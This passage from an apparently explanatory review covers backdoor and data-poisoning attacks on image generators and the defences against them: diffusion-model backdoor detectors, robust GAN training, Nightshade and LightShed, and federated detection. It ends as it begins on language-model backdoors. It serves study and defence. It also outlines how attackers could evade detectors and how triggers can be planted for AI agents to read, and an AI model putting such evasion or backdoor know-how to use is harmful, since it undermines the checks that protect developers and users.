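A small neural network $G$ then learns to predict the change in these numbers from the current state and the step number. The predicted next state is

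$$\hat r_{t+1} = r_t + G(r_t, t)$$

The step number matters because a change that is normal early in denoising may be abnormal later. When a new prompt arrives, NDDL compares each prediction with what the model actually did:

$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\|r_{t+1} - \hat r_{t+1}\|^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the list. It averages these errors over windows of five steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's anomaly score $S$. Suppose three windows have average errors of 0.9, 2.1 and 1.2. The score is 2.1, whereas an average over all 15 steps would be 1.4 and would partly hide the disturbance.

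To set the threshold, NDDL scores a separate set of clean prompts and takes the mean score plus $m$ standard deviations. With a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and $m = 3$, the threshold would be 1.6. NDDL would flag the example above, but would miss it if it averaged over all the steps.

To locate the trigger, NDDL replaces each word in turn with words that carry little meaning, such as "the", "some" and "with". It first discards any substitute that noticeably changes the scores of clean prompts. For word $i$ it then calculates

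$$C_i = S(p) - \mathrm{median}_v\, S(p^{(i \to v)})$$

where $p^{(i \to v)}$ is the prompt with word $i$ replaced by $v$. A large drop in the score means that the word was probably part of the trigger. NDDL found the complete trigger in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of those with a whole-sentence trigger. T2IShield managed 86.8% and 73.8%. The search is expensive, though. With nine substitutes, a 15-word prompt needs 135 further runs.

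Against BadT2I, NDDL's accuracy was 99.0% with all three parts combined, but only 63.5% with attention alone, 59.5% with the partly denoised image alone and 58.7% with the noise alone. The noise result is puzzling because the noise features include the step-to-step change that Backdoor Sentinel uses by itself. Backdoor Sentinel reports 93.6% accuracy on the same model against a one-token version of the same attack. The two tests may have used different targets, or NDDL's network may use that signal poorly.

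### When only the prompt and the picture are available

A customer of an online service cannot see these internal signals. UFID (2025) needs only black-box access. It generates pictures from several variations of the prompt and compares every pair. If a trigger forces the model to produce one fixed picture, the pictures will look alike even when the rest of the prompt changes. UFID treats the pictures as points in a network, with links weighted by similarity, and flags the prompt when the links are strong overall.

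Using image similarity to detect triggers works when the backdoor replaces the whole picture. *BlackMirror* reports an average similarity of 0.94 for prompts with a VillanDiffusion trigger and 0.82 for ordinary ones. For a BadT2I backdoor that turned dogs into cats, the averages were 0.757 with the trigger and 0.748 without it, too close for any threshold to separate the two groups well, because the rest of each picture still followed the prompt.

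BlackMirror compares the objects in a picture with those in its prompt. For example, the prompt "A dog sleeps on a bed near the window" might start with an invisible trigger character and produce a picture containing a cat. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, lists the objects in the picture several times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of these lists. The bed and the window are in both the prompt and the picture, but the dog is missing from the picture and the cat is not in the prompt, so both animals are suspicious.

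Image generators often add or omit things even without a backdoor, so BlackMirror checks whether a mismatch between the prompt and the picture persists when the prompt changes. It removes some of the objects that appear in both, such as a bed, and generates five new pictures. It then asks the vision-language model whether each picture contains the unrequested object, such as a cat, and records the probability of "yes". If the average exceeds 0.999, it flags the prompt. For missing objects, it uses the probability of "no". It asks similar questions about inserted patches and unrequested styles.

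The second stage cut the share of clean prompts that BlackMirror wrongly flagged from 93% to 15%. BlackMirror's average F1 was 89.5%, compared with 72.3% for UFID, though UFID did better against VillanDiffusion, where the target was a fixed picture. The paper's text reports false alarms below 5% for backdoors that replace an object, but its results show 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit. Many of the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that some groups contained only 25 prompts.

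BlackMirror also depends on the vision-language model detecting the substitution. When the BadT2I backdoor replaced motorbikes with bikes, BlackMirror caught only 52% of the triggered prompts, perhaps because the two objects have similar names and shapes. Each check took about 25 seconds on two graphics cards, so a busy service could hardly run it on every request.

### How much do the scores mean?

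*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* compares five detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 71.5% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| T2IShield | 84.8% | 85.3% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
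| NaviT2I | 96.3% | 94.8% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| STEDF | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 89.3% |
| NDDL | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

STEDF (2026) looks for characteristic patterns in the model's weights and in how its behaviour changes over the denoising steps. It comes from the same paper as STEBA, the hardest attack in the comparison. NDDL's lead over STEDF is small except on STEBA, where it is 7.5 points, rising to 13.9 points on the larger SDXL model.

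The AUROC values in this comparison are almost identical to the accuracies. For example, NDDL on STEBA has an AUROC of 97.0% and an accuracy of 96.8%. A score that classifies prompts this accurately would usually have an AUROC above 99%. The AUROC values may have been calculated from the final yes-or-no decisions, in which case they add almost no information to the accuracies.

NDDL was less accurate on newer models that replace the U-Net with a transformer. Against Rickrolling, its accuracy fell to 91.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 83.8% for NaviT2I and 42.2% for UFID. On PixArt-α, another transformer model, NDDL scored 92.3%. These results are still good, but the error rates are several times higher than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where NDDL's accuracy was 98.2%.

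Other papers report very different results for the older detectors. Their scores against EvilEdit show how large the disagreement is. Where a paper tested both versions of T2IShield, the table gives the better one:

| Where the test appears | T2IShield | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* | 85.3% accuracy | 94.8% accuracy |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | 51.0% accuracy | 63.4% accuracy |
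| *BlackMirror* | 43% caught, 73% false alarms | 62% caught, 18% false alarms |
| Chen and colleagues | 35% caught | 22% caught |

The papers may disagree partly because they define a triggered prompt differently. In Backdoor Sentinel's experiments, the EvilEdit trigger produced its target only 46.8% of the time. A detector that flagged exactly the prompts on which the trigger worked would have an accuracy of about 73% if every prompt containing the trigger counted as triggered. Backdoor Sentinel's accuracy was 74.4%, so this apparently mediocre result may be close to the best one could expect. BlackMirror's evaluation avoids this problem by counting a prompt as benign if the trigger failed.

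The papers also use different targets and thresholds, and each ranks its own method first or close to first. BlackMirror has the highest average F1 of the black-box methods tested in its paper. Backdoor Sentinel outperforms the other methods on all five attacks in its main comparison, with an average accuracy of 86.1%. None of the three 2026 papers compares its method with the other two, so NDDL's 98% and BlackMirror's 89.5% do not show which method is better. The evidence that UFID misses partial changes is stronger, because several groups found the same weakness.

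### What happens when triggers are rare?

In these tests about half the prompts carry a trigger. On a real service the share would be tiny. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is triggered, and a detector makes 1% errors of each kind, so it misses 1% of triggered prompts and flags 1% of clean ones. Out of 10 million prompts:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 100 | 99 |
| Clean | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

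Only 99 of the 100,098 flagged prompts contain a trigger, or about one in 1,000. If the operator blocked every flagged prompt, it would stop 99 attacks but also block about 100,000 legitimate requests. With BlackMirror's 15% false-alarm rate, it would block 1.5 million legitimate requests.

For half the flagged prompts to actually carry a trigger, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Even with no false alarms, a test on 1,000 clean prompts could show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.3%. Demonstrating a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean prompts, again with no false alarms.

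The flags are more useful if the operator looks at them together. If a harmless but unusual character occurs in 100 of the 10 million prompts, a 1% error rate would produce about one flag among those 100. Finding 99 flags would be overwhelming evidence that the character matters. This method would help find a planted word, but it would work less well for a trigger with many different wordings. The operator could also run the slower search for a trigger on flagged prompts only, as T2IShield does to remove false alarms.

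### Semantic triggers

SemBD, the attack whose trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase, was much harder to detect. Chen and colleagues tested three detectors against it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a target made up of several objects and then with a single-object target. The table shows the share of prompts flagged:

| Detector | Clean model | SemBD, several objects | SemBD, one object |
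|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 9.8% | 12.0% | 34.0% |
| UFID | 18.7% | 20.1% | 15.7% |
| T2IShield, distance between maps | 11.4% | 25.8% | 100% |
| T2IShield, covariance of maps | 5.4% | 2.0% | 98.0% |

When the target contained several objects, NaviT2I and UFID flagged hardly more prompts than they did on a clean model. The distance version of T2IShield retained a weak signal, while the covariance version flagged fewer prompts than on the clean model. Both versions caught nearly every triggered prompt when the target was a single object, so T2IShield failed mainly because of the choice of target rather than the semantic trigger. NaviT2I probably struggled because the trigger's meaning is spread over words such as "cat" and "butterfly". Masking such a word changes the model's activity in any prompt.

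Chen and colleagues did not test BlackMirror, Backdoor Sentinel or NDDL. BlackMirror might detect the wrong objects in the picture but still discard the mismatch. If the garden appeared in both the prompt and the picture, BlackMirror could remove it from the prompt, which usually switches this backdoor off. The wrong objects would then disappear from the new pictures, and the mismatch would look accidental.

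NDDL and other methods that look only inside the denoiser could not detect a trigger if a corrupted text encoder gave the triggered prompt exactly the same encoding as an innocent target prompt. An unmodified denoiser would then behave just as if the user had typed the target prompt. NDDL detected Rickrolling with 98.2% accuracy, so the attack as tested did not produce an exact match. If an attack did, a defender could still compare the picture with what the user asked for.

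### Attackers who know the detector

To avoid the signs that earlier detectors used, IBA hides its trigger in sentence structure and adds a training penalty aimed at the attention signal. In Chen and colleagues' tests, T2IShield caught at most 4.0% of IBA's triggered prompts, but NaviT2I caught 83.0%, so an attack that evades one detector may still be caught by another. IBA also made ordinary pictures much worse, with an FID of 48.7 compared with 24.5 for a clean model.

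Backdoor Sentinel includes three tests of its own weaknesses. In one, the attacker trained the backdoor with an extra penalty, equal to a weight $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring noise predictions. Detection got worse as $\alpha$ increased, but so did the pictures, with or without the trigger. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the penalty pushes the differences towards zero, which is also abnormal for a clean model. An attacker could try to match the clean pattern instead, and might do less damage to the pictures.

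In another test, the attacker trained the backdoor only on the late denoising steps, which Backdoor Sentinel doesn't check. The backdoor never worked, because the picture's main contents are already set by then. Backdoors trained on the earlier steps succeeded 100% of the time, but Backdoor Sentinel detected them with 93% to 94% accuracy. The remaining test changed the guidance setting, which reduced detection until the defender used a baseline with the same setting.

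The NDDL paper reports no test against an attacker who knows the method, but its mathematics suggests a possible attack. Suppose the prediction error on clean prompts is at most $\eta$ at some step, and the backdoor shifts that step by $\delta$. The error on a triggered prompt is then at least $\|\delta\| - \eta$, so a shift larger than $2\eta$ produces a larger error than any clean prompt does. A smaller shift may not, so an attacker could copy NDDL's predictor and penalise large shifts during training. It is unknown whether a backdoor would survive that penalty.

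### Repairing the model after a detection

A company that finds a triggered prompt could replace the model, but might lose what the model had learned from the company's own data. Backdoor Sentinel offers a repair that starts from a single flagged prompt and doesn't require identifying the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt, adding details before or after the original wording but leaving it unchanged so that the trigger stays in. The suspect model and a reference model then each produce a picture for every version.

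The repair adds noise to both pictures and trains the suspect model with the loss

$$\|\hat\epsilon(x_{\text{ref},t}) - \epsilon\|^2 + \lambda\cos\!\big(\hat\epsilon(x_{\text{ref},t}),\, \hat\epsilon(x_{\text{poison},t})\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{ref},t}$ and $x_{\text{poison},t}$ are the noisy pictures from the reference and suspect models, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The squared term trains the model to denoise the correct picture when given the triggered prompt. The cosine term makes the model's predictions for the correct and malicious pictures less alike, which disrupts denoising towards the attacker's target. Training covers only the part of denoising where the detector found anomalies, such as the first 20% for BadT2I. It takes 50 updates, or about three minutes on one A100 GPU.

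On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the repair reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 84.9% to 1.5%. Without the cosine term, the rate was still 39.2%. With training spread over all the steps, it was 29.7%, though in a test on BadT2I, four times as many updates reduced that attack's success rate to 0.3%. The more usual approach of locating the trigger and erasing its meaning did badly against EvilEdit. One such method, UCE, cut the success rate to 0.6% but raised the FID on clean prompts from 36 to 112.

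Backdoor Sentinel's repair reduced image quality on clean prompts in three of the four models, raising FID by between 4 and 8 points. It lowered FID by nearly 20 points in the fourth model, which had been badly damaged by a backdoor planted with a method for teaching a model new objects from a few pictures. So the average FID hardly changed, going from 42.9 to 42.4.

The repair needs a reference model that responds properly to the flagged prompt. This can be an older or weaker model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the reference in a repair of SDXL that cut the attack's success rates to between 0% and 5.5%. Someone should compare the two models' pictures before starting the repair, since most flags on a real service would be false alarms. Because the training starts from one prompt, a model with several unrelated backdoors would probably need a separate detection and repair for each.

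## How can training be protected when some of the data is poisoned?

A developer who trains a model instead of downloading one can try to keep poisoned data from affecting it. An ordinary GAN has no protection because its objective weights every training example equally. If 5% of the pictures in a set of portraits are handwritten digits, the ideal generator produces digits 5% of the time, although this kind of poison gives the attacker no trigger.

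A developer could remove the digits by hand from a small dataset, but not from hundreds of millions of scraped images. Some researchers have therefore changed the training objective so that suspicious examples count for less.

### Why a few outliers matter so much

Most of these methods start from the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least work it would take to turn one distribution into another. If the training set and the generator's output were two heaps of sand, it would be the average distance that each grain had to travel:

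$$\mathcal{W}(P_X, P_G) = \min_{\pi} \iint c(x,y)\,\pi(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

Here $P_X$ is the distribution of the training data and $P_G$ is the distribution of the generated pictures. The plan $\pi(x,y)$ sets how much sand moves from $x$ to $y$, and $c(x,y)$ is the distance between them. The plan has to use all of the first heap and reproduce the second exactly, so it has to include the outliers.

Suppose the portraits are at an average distance of 1 from the generator's pictures and the digits are at an average distance of 21. If 5% of the data is digits, the total distance can be as high as $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 21 = 2$. The digits account for more than half of that distance, so the generator can reduce it greatly by learning to draw them.

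Nobody can compute the best plan directly for a large set of images. A Wasserstein GAN uses an equivalent formula:

$$\mathcal{W}(P_X, P_G) = \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))]$$

The discriminator $D$ now gives each picture a score instead of a probability. The scores of two pictures can differ by at most the distance between the pictures. Training the discriminator widens the gap between the scores of real and generated pictures, and training the generator narrows it.

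### Learning which examples to ignore

Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi (2020), in *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation*, gave each training picture a weight $w(x)$ and let the training process set it:

$$\min_{w,\,G}\;\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_x[w(x)D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))]$$

$$\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}_x[w(x)] = 1,\qquad w(x) \ge 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_x[(w(x)-1)^2] \le 2\rho$$

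A third neural network computes the weights and is trained to minimize the same loss as the generator. The discriminator tends to give its highest scores to real pictures unlike anything the generator makes. Lowering the weights of those pictures reduces the loss, so the pictures that are hardest to generate end up counting least.

The relaxation parameter $\rho$ limits how uneven the weights can be. At $\rho = 0$ every weight is 1, which gives an ordinary Wasserstein GAN. With no limit, training could put all the weight on the few pictures the generator already makes well.

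The right value of $\rho$ depends on the contamination fraction $\gamma$. If five of 100 pictures are digits, the digits should ideally have a weight of 0 and the other 95 pictures a weight of 100/95, or about 1.05, to keep the average at 1. The average of $(w-1)^2$ is then 0.053, so $\rho$ has to be at least half of that, or 0.026. The general formula is $\rho = \gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$.

### What the theorem guarantees

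Theorem 2 of the paper limits how much the outliers can inflate the robust distance, meaning the distance that remains after the best allowed reweighting. Let $P_c$ be the clean data and $P_a$ the outliers, and suppose that the outliers are $k$ times as far from the clean data as the generator is:

$$\mathcal{W}(P_a, P_c) = k\,\mathcal{W}(P_c, P_G), \qquad k \ge 1$$

The ratio of the robust distance to the clean one then satisfies

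$$\frac{\mathcal{W}^{\text{rob}}_{\rho}(P_X, P_G)}{\mathcal{W}(P_c, P_G)} \;\le\; 1 + k\beta, \qquad \beta = \max\!\Big(0,\; \gamma - \sqrt{2\rho\gamma(1-\gamma)}\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is the smallest share of the total weight that reweighting can leave to the outliers. The proof is short. The limit on the weights lets the outliers' share move away from $\gamma$ by at most the square root in the formula, which gives $\beta$. With that share, the distance is at most $1 + k\beta$ times the clean distance, because the outliers are at most $k+1$ times as far from the generator as the clean data is.

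With 5% contamination and $k = 20$, the bound falls as follows:

| $\rho$ | Outliers' share after reweighting | Bound, as a multiple of the clean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 2.00 |
| 0.005 | 2.8% | 1.56 |
| 0.01 | 1.9% | 1.38 |
| 0.026 | 0% | 1.00 |

A developer who underestimates the contamination still gets some protection. If $\rho$ is 0.026 but the true contamination is 10%, the bound is 1.62, compared with 3 for an ordinary Wasserstein GAN.

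The multiple $k$ also changes during training. As the generator improves, its distance from the clean data shrinks, so the same outliers become relatively farther away. Once an ordinary GAN has learned the clean data, training therefore pushes it more and more to learn the outliers.

### How well does reweighting work?

Balaji and colleagues mixed images of handwritten digits or random noise into a training set of CIFAR10 photographs, then compared the generated pictures with clean CIFAR10. In one test with digits, the FID (lower is better) was 37.5 at $\rho = 0$, 34.7 at 0.01, 29.9 at 0.1 and 30.2 at 0.15, so the method doesn't seem to need a precise value of $\rho$. The learned weights clearly separated the digits from the photographs.

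Another test used a set of sketches that already contained photographs and other stray images. An ordinary GAN reproduced some of the stray images, while the robust one made only pictures that looked like sketches. This test was more realistic because nobody had chosen the stray images to be easy, but the evidence consists of sample pictures.

The obvious danger is that the method will treat rare but legitimate pictures as outliers. Balaji and colleagues checked for this by training GANs on celebrity faces with few men and using a classifier to count the men in the output:

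| Men in the training data | Men generated by the ordinary GAN | Men generated by the robust GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 21.3% | 21.5% |

The robust GAN clearly kept generating men when they made up 20% of the training images. The result at 2% is weaker, because both models seem to produce men at more than twice the rate in the training data. Some of these may be women mislabelled by the classifier. Men's and women's faces are also fairly similar as images, so a more distinctive minority could still disappear. Balaji and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest inspecting the images with the lowest weights. A developer should probably do that anyway, because the low weights mark those images as possibly poisoned.

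### A smaller change to the objective

Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, managed without a weight network. They allowed the distance to discard a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data and showed that this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the discriminator's objective:

$$\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] - (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))] - \varepsilon \max_x D(x)$$

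The last term is the discriminator's highest score for any real picture, which in practice means any in the current batch. The change takes one line of code.

For example, suppose a batch contains 19 portraits that each score 1 and one digit that scores 10, while the generated pictures average 0.5. The real pictures then average 1.45, and the digit contributes 0.5 of that. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the penalty is $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, which cancels the digit's contribution. The remaining 0.475 is 0.95 times the gap between the portraits' average score and that of the generated pictures. Raising the digit's score further doesn't improve the discriminator's objective, so training doesn't push the generator towards producing digits.

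They tested this on StyleGAN 2, a successor to the face generator that Rawat and colleagues attacked. They trained two models on the same mixture of 80% celebrity faces and 20% handwritten digits, one with the usual objective and one with the new penalty. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.25, a little above the true contamination rate, and left the other settings at their defaults. After about 20 hours of training on one V100 processor, the output of the model with the penalty was largely free of digits.

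The samples shown are good evidence that the method can cope with a large GAN and heavy contamination, but the researchers give no FID or count of the remaining digits. If the generator still made digits 2% of the time, a set of 30 samples would contain none more than half the time.

They did measure FID on CIFAR10 with 5% random noise, using $\varepsilon = 0.07$. The control in this comparison is the GAN of Balaji and colleagues with its weights switched off:

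| Training method | After 20,000 batches | After 60,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2 | 39.1 | 31.4 |
| Learned weights | 60.9 | 35.5 | 30.4 |
| Penalty on the highest score | 38.6 | 22.1 | 18.9 |

Most of the improvement here came from the penalty, with little from the learned weights. Robustness may not fully explain the penalty's effect. Balaji and colleagues reported an FID of 28.5 for the same type of network trained on clean CIFAR10, so ignoring the noise perfectly should not have lowered the FID to 18.9. Scores from different experiments aren't strictly comparable, but the penalty probably also improved training in general. Training with the penalty on clean data would have shown whether it did.

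### Why should it work at all?

*Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2024), a later version by the same researchers, describes a gap in the theory. The objective does not favor a clean generator over one that reproduces the poisoned data. A generator that makes only faces has a robust distance of zero because discarding the digits from the training data leaves a perfect match. A generator that makes 20% digits also has a robust distance of zero because it matches the training data without discarding anything.

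The theorem's guarantee also holds for a generator that makes digits and leaves out some of the faces, as long as the missing faces are no more than $\varepsilon$ of the data. In practice, the generator seems to learn the large group of similar pictures first, and then little in the training pushes it to learn the rest. This is plausible, but Nietert and colleagues leave a proper explanation to future work. Until then, a developer should check the output rather than rely on the theorem.

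The distance itself is easier to justify. Nietert and colleagues proved in the 2022 paper that discarding $\varepsilon$ of the data recovers the exact clean distance if every outlier is farther from the clean data than any two clean examples are from each other. When both distributions contain outliers, the two sets of outliers must also be that far apart. Even digits among portraits may not meet this strict condition if the images are compared by pixels, because a white digit on a black background could be closer to a dark portrait than that portrait is to a bright one. The StyleGAN 2 result suggests that the method can work when the condition isn't met, but the guarantee doesn't apply then.

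The same condition gives a way to choose $\varepsilon$ when the contamination level is unknown. The developer computes the robust distance for several values of $\varepsilon$ and plots the results. The distance, suitably scaled, drops steeply while each increase in $\varepsilon$ still removes very distant outliers, then more slowly once they are gone. The curve bends at the true contamination level, provided that the outliers are far away.

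### Limiting the influence of any small group

Another approach makes no assumption about where the outliers lie. *Distribution Estimation of Contaminated Data via DNN-based MoM-GANs* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2022) analyses a GAN that splits the training data into $K$ blocks, averages the discriminator's scores in each block and uses the median of those averages. If the block averages are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 40, the median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the last average were 4,000.

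The method can handle only a limited number of outliers. In the worst case, each outlier falls into a different block, so there must be more than twice as many blocks as outliers. With 50,000 pictures and 5% contamination, the 2,500 outliers require over 5,000 blocks, each with fewer than ten pictures. With 20% contamination, each block would hold fewer than three. Averages over so few pictures are noisy, and the error bound proved by Xie and colleagues grows with the number of blocks. The method therefore suits rare poison of an unknown kind better than the heavy contamination in the StyleGAN 2 test.

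Nietert and colleagues also included an earlier GAN of this type in their CIFAR10 comparison. Its FID was a poor 40.8, which they thought was partly due to its different architecture.

### Using examples of the poison

A developer who already has examples of the unwanted data can give them to the discriminator. Tian, Su and Yu (2023), in *Leveraging Contaminated Datasets to Learn Clean-Data Distribution with Purified Generative Adversarial Networks*, did this with a method called PuriGAN. Its discriminator learns to give a score of 1 to the contaminated training set, and a score of 0 to both generated pictures and a separate collection of unwanted ones. It does so by minimising

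$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[(D(x)-1)^2] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{generated}}[D(x)^2] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{unwanted}}[D(x)^2]$$

Unwanted pictures appear in both the first and the last term, so their scores fall between 0 and 1. A larger $\lambda$ pushes these scores towards 0, which steers the generator away from making such pictures. Tian and colleagues proved that the generator learns only the wanted data if $\lambda$ grows without limit and no picture could be both wanted and unwanted. Their experiments used $\lambda = 1$, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them.

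A second version avoids both conditions. Its discriminator aims for a score of

$$d = \frac{2p-1}{p+1}$$

on the separate collection, where $p$ is the share of the training set that is wanted. With 60% wanted data, $d$ is 0.125. This value makes the competing terms balance. If the generator makes only wanted pictures, the best discriminator gives every picture the same score, here 0.375, and the generator has nothing left to correct. The developer has to estimate $p$, but small errors made little difference in the tests.

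For most of the tests, the researchers picked one category of a dataset as wanted and added pictures from five others until these made up 40% of the training set. For the celebrity faces, they separated bald people from the rest. The separate collection of unwanted pictures was a fifth of the size of the training set. The average FIDs over ten runs were:

| Dataset | Ordinary GAN | Filter first, then train | PuriGAN, second version |
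|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 26.9 | 15.2 | 9.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.4 | 46.9 | 34.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.5 | 26.4 | 19.6 |
| CelebA (faces) | 49.3 | 44.8 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 61.1 | 59.3 | 52.7 |

The middle column shows results for a GAN trained on the pictures left after a classifier removed those it labelled unwanted. This worked less well because the classifier's mistakes affected what the GAN learned. The gap on CIFAR10 is uncertain because the scores varied by about 10 points between runs, though some of that variation comes from the choice of categories.

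A training set of 10,000 pictures would need 2,000 examples of the unwanted data to match these conditions. Collecting that many is realistic for something familiar, such as watermarked stock photographs, but not for an attack nobody has seen before. Tian and colleagues also expect the method to work less well when wanted and unwanted pictures look alike.

### Poison that resembles clean data

Digits mixed in with portraits are easy to spot, but attackers can use poison that is harder to detect. Nightshade, a tool from Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and others at the University of Chicago, makes poisoned data that looks almost identical to clean data. They described it in 2023 and released it to the public in early 2024. It attacks text-to-image models by training them to associate a word with the wrong meaning.

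To make a model draw cats when a user asks for dogs, Nightshade starts with an ordinary photograph of a dog, an honest caption and a picture of a cat. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the photograph that minimises

$$\|F(x_{\text{dog}} + \delta) - F(x_{\text{cat}})\|$$

where $F$ is an image encoder like the one the target model uses, and a limit on the visible change keeps the photograph looking normal. A person still sees a dog with a correct caption. To the model in training, the picture is numerically close to a cat, so the model gradually learns to connect the word "dog" with cats.

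Fewer than 100 of these pictures were enough to corrupt a prompt in SDXL. So few can affect a model trained on hundreds of millions of images because they only have to compete with the other pictures of the same concept. If a dataset contains 10,000 pictures of some uncommon object, 100 poisoned ones are 1% of them. The poisoned pictures also push the model in the same direction, while ordinary pictures vary. However, the SDXL test gave an existing model further training, so it doesn't show that 100 pictures would poison a model trained from scratch.

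The damage spread to related concepts. Poisoning "dog" also affected prompts for puppies, huskies and wolves, so the problem is hard to avoid by rewording the prompt. Poisoning many unrelated concepts at once made the model worse at generating images in general.

Methods that look for distant outliers can detect little here, because a poisoned picture of a dog has almost the same pixels as a clean one, and the encoder places it among ordinary cats. Only the combination of picture and caption is unusual. Balaji and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the pixel case, because it assumes that the outliers are at least as far from the clean data as the generator is.

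### Filtering scraped images

The Nightshade paper tested several defences that a developer might use on scraped data, and none reliably stopped the attack. One was to discard examples with an unusually high training loss, but many clean pictures have a high loss too. Another was to watch for a sudden increase in pictures of one concept. Nightshade needs so few poisoned pictures that the increase may be too small to notice, and the popularity of a subject also changes for innocent reasons.

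Another defence that has been tested is a filter that compares each picture with its caption. Developers already use such filters to remove mislabelled images, and they work well against crude poison, such as a cat with the caption "dog". But the filter's model can still match a Nightshade picture to the caption "dog", because the attacker designed the change for a different encoder. Replacing the captions with machine-written ones has the same weakness, since the captioning model also labels the picture "dog".

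LightShed, which researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented in 2025, was much more successful. Because anyone can download Nightshade, a developer can run it on their own pictures to produce any number of matching clean and poisoned copies. LightShed uses these pairs to train a network that estimates what Nightshade has added to a picture. If it finds a substantial change, it flags the picture and can subtract the change to recover something close to the original. It detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy.

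A defender can therefore easily meet PuriGAN's main requirement, a supply of known poison, when the attack is a public tool. This would not be possible if the attacker's method were private, although LightShed also worked against some related tools that it had not been trained on.

High accuracy is also more useful for filtering training data than for screening prompts. A detector that wrongly flags 0.02% of clean pictures would throw away 100,000 good pictures from a set of 500 million, and the developer would hardly miss them. Wrongly blocking 100,000 customers' requests would be a much bigger problem for a service.

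### Attack or self-defence?

Nightshade proposes poisoning images as a last resort against companies that ignore requests not to scrape them. Artists have found their work in training sets without having agreed to its use, and models trained on it can compete with them for commissions. Websites can ask scrapers to stay away but often can't force them to. The poison affects only those who take the images, and if it makes unlicensed data risky enough, paying for a licence becomes the cheaper choice.

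Developers see the same pictures as data poisoning, and they are technically right. The pictures can also harm people who had no part in the scraping, such as a university group that uses a public dataset or the customers of a company that builds on someone else's model. A business could use the same method to sabotage a competitor's brand name, and a political group could use it to distort pictures of its opponents. A developer who finds a poisoned picture can't tell from the pixels who made it or why.

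A developer can protect the model either by discarding the flagged pictures, as the artists wanted, or by cleaning them and training on them against the artists' wishes. LightShed can support either choice. Its creators presented it as a warning that artists should not rely too heavily on the current tools, and as a step towards better ones.

### When several hospitals train one GAN

Filtering requires someone to see the data. In federated training, no one sees another hospital's images, so a malicious hospital can skip any filter the others agree to use. In Jin and Li's attack, the malicious hospital did this and pasted patches onto its images. Their defence, FedDetect, therefore relies on the hospitals' training losses.

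FedDetect lowers the weight of hospitals it flags, roughly as Balaji and colleagues lower the weight of suspect pictures. Suppose four hospitals, one of them an attacker, start with equal weight, and each flag halves a hospital's weight. After three flags against the attacker, its share of the average falls from 25% to 4%, once the server has rescaled the weights to add up to one. But the attacker has full influence during the warm-up period, before detection begins.

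The comparison also suggests how an attacker could evade FedDetect. Reweighting can miss a poisoned picture that resembles clean data, and FedDetect could miss a malicious hospital that keeps its loss normal. The hospital could, for example, add Nightshade-like changes to its images instead of a patch that stops its generator from learning. It is unknown whether this would do enough damage to the shared model.

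FedDetect ignores any round in which it flags at least half the hospitals, so two colluding attackers among four hospitals could also disable it by always triggering the alarm together.

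## Do the same attacks and defences apply to language models?

Poisoned data alone can plant a backdoor in a language model, which it cannot do in a GAN, whose latent vectors never appear in the training data. A language model learns to predict each token of a document from the tokens before it, by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

One document can contain both a trigger and the text that the attacker wants to follow it. If enough of these documents get into the training set, ordinary training teaches the model to produce that text after the trigger.

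Triggers are easy to deliver because anyone can type one. An attacker can also leave one on a web page or in a file to be read by an agent, which is a language model that uses tools, for example to run commands on a computer. Harm is harder to measure in text than in images because it depends on what the text means. For example, adding the single word "not" to a piece of medical advice reverses it. A backdoor that always produces the same insult is easy to detect, but one that produces insecure code is harder to detect because the code differs each time and can look normal.

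### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many poisoned training samples it takes to attack a language model. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

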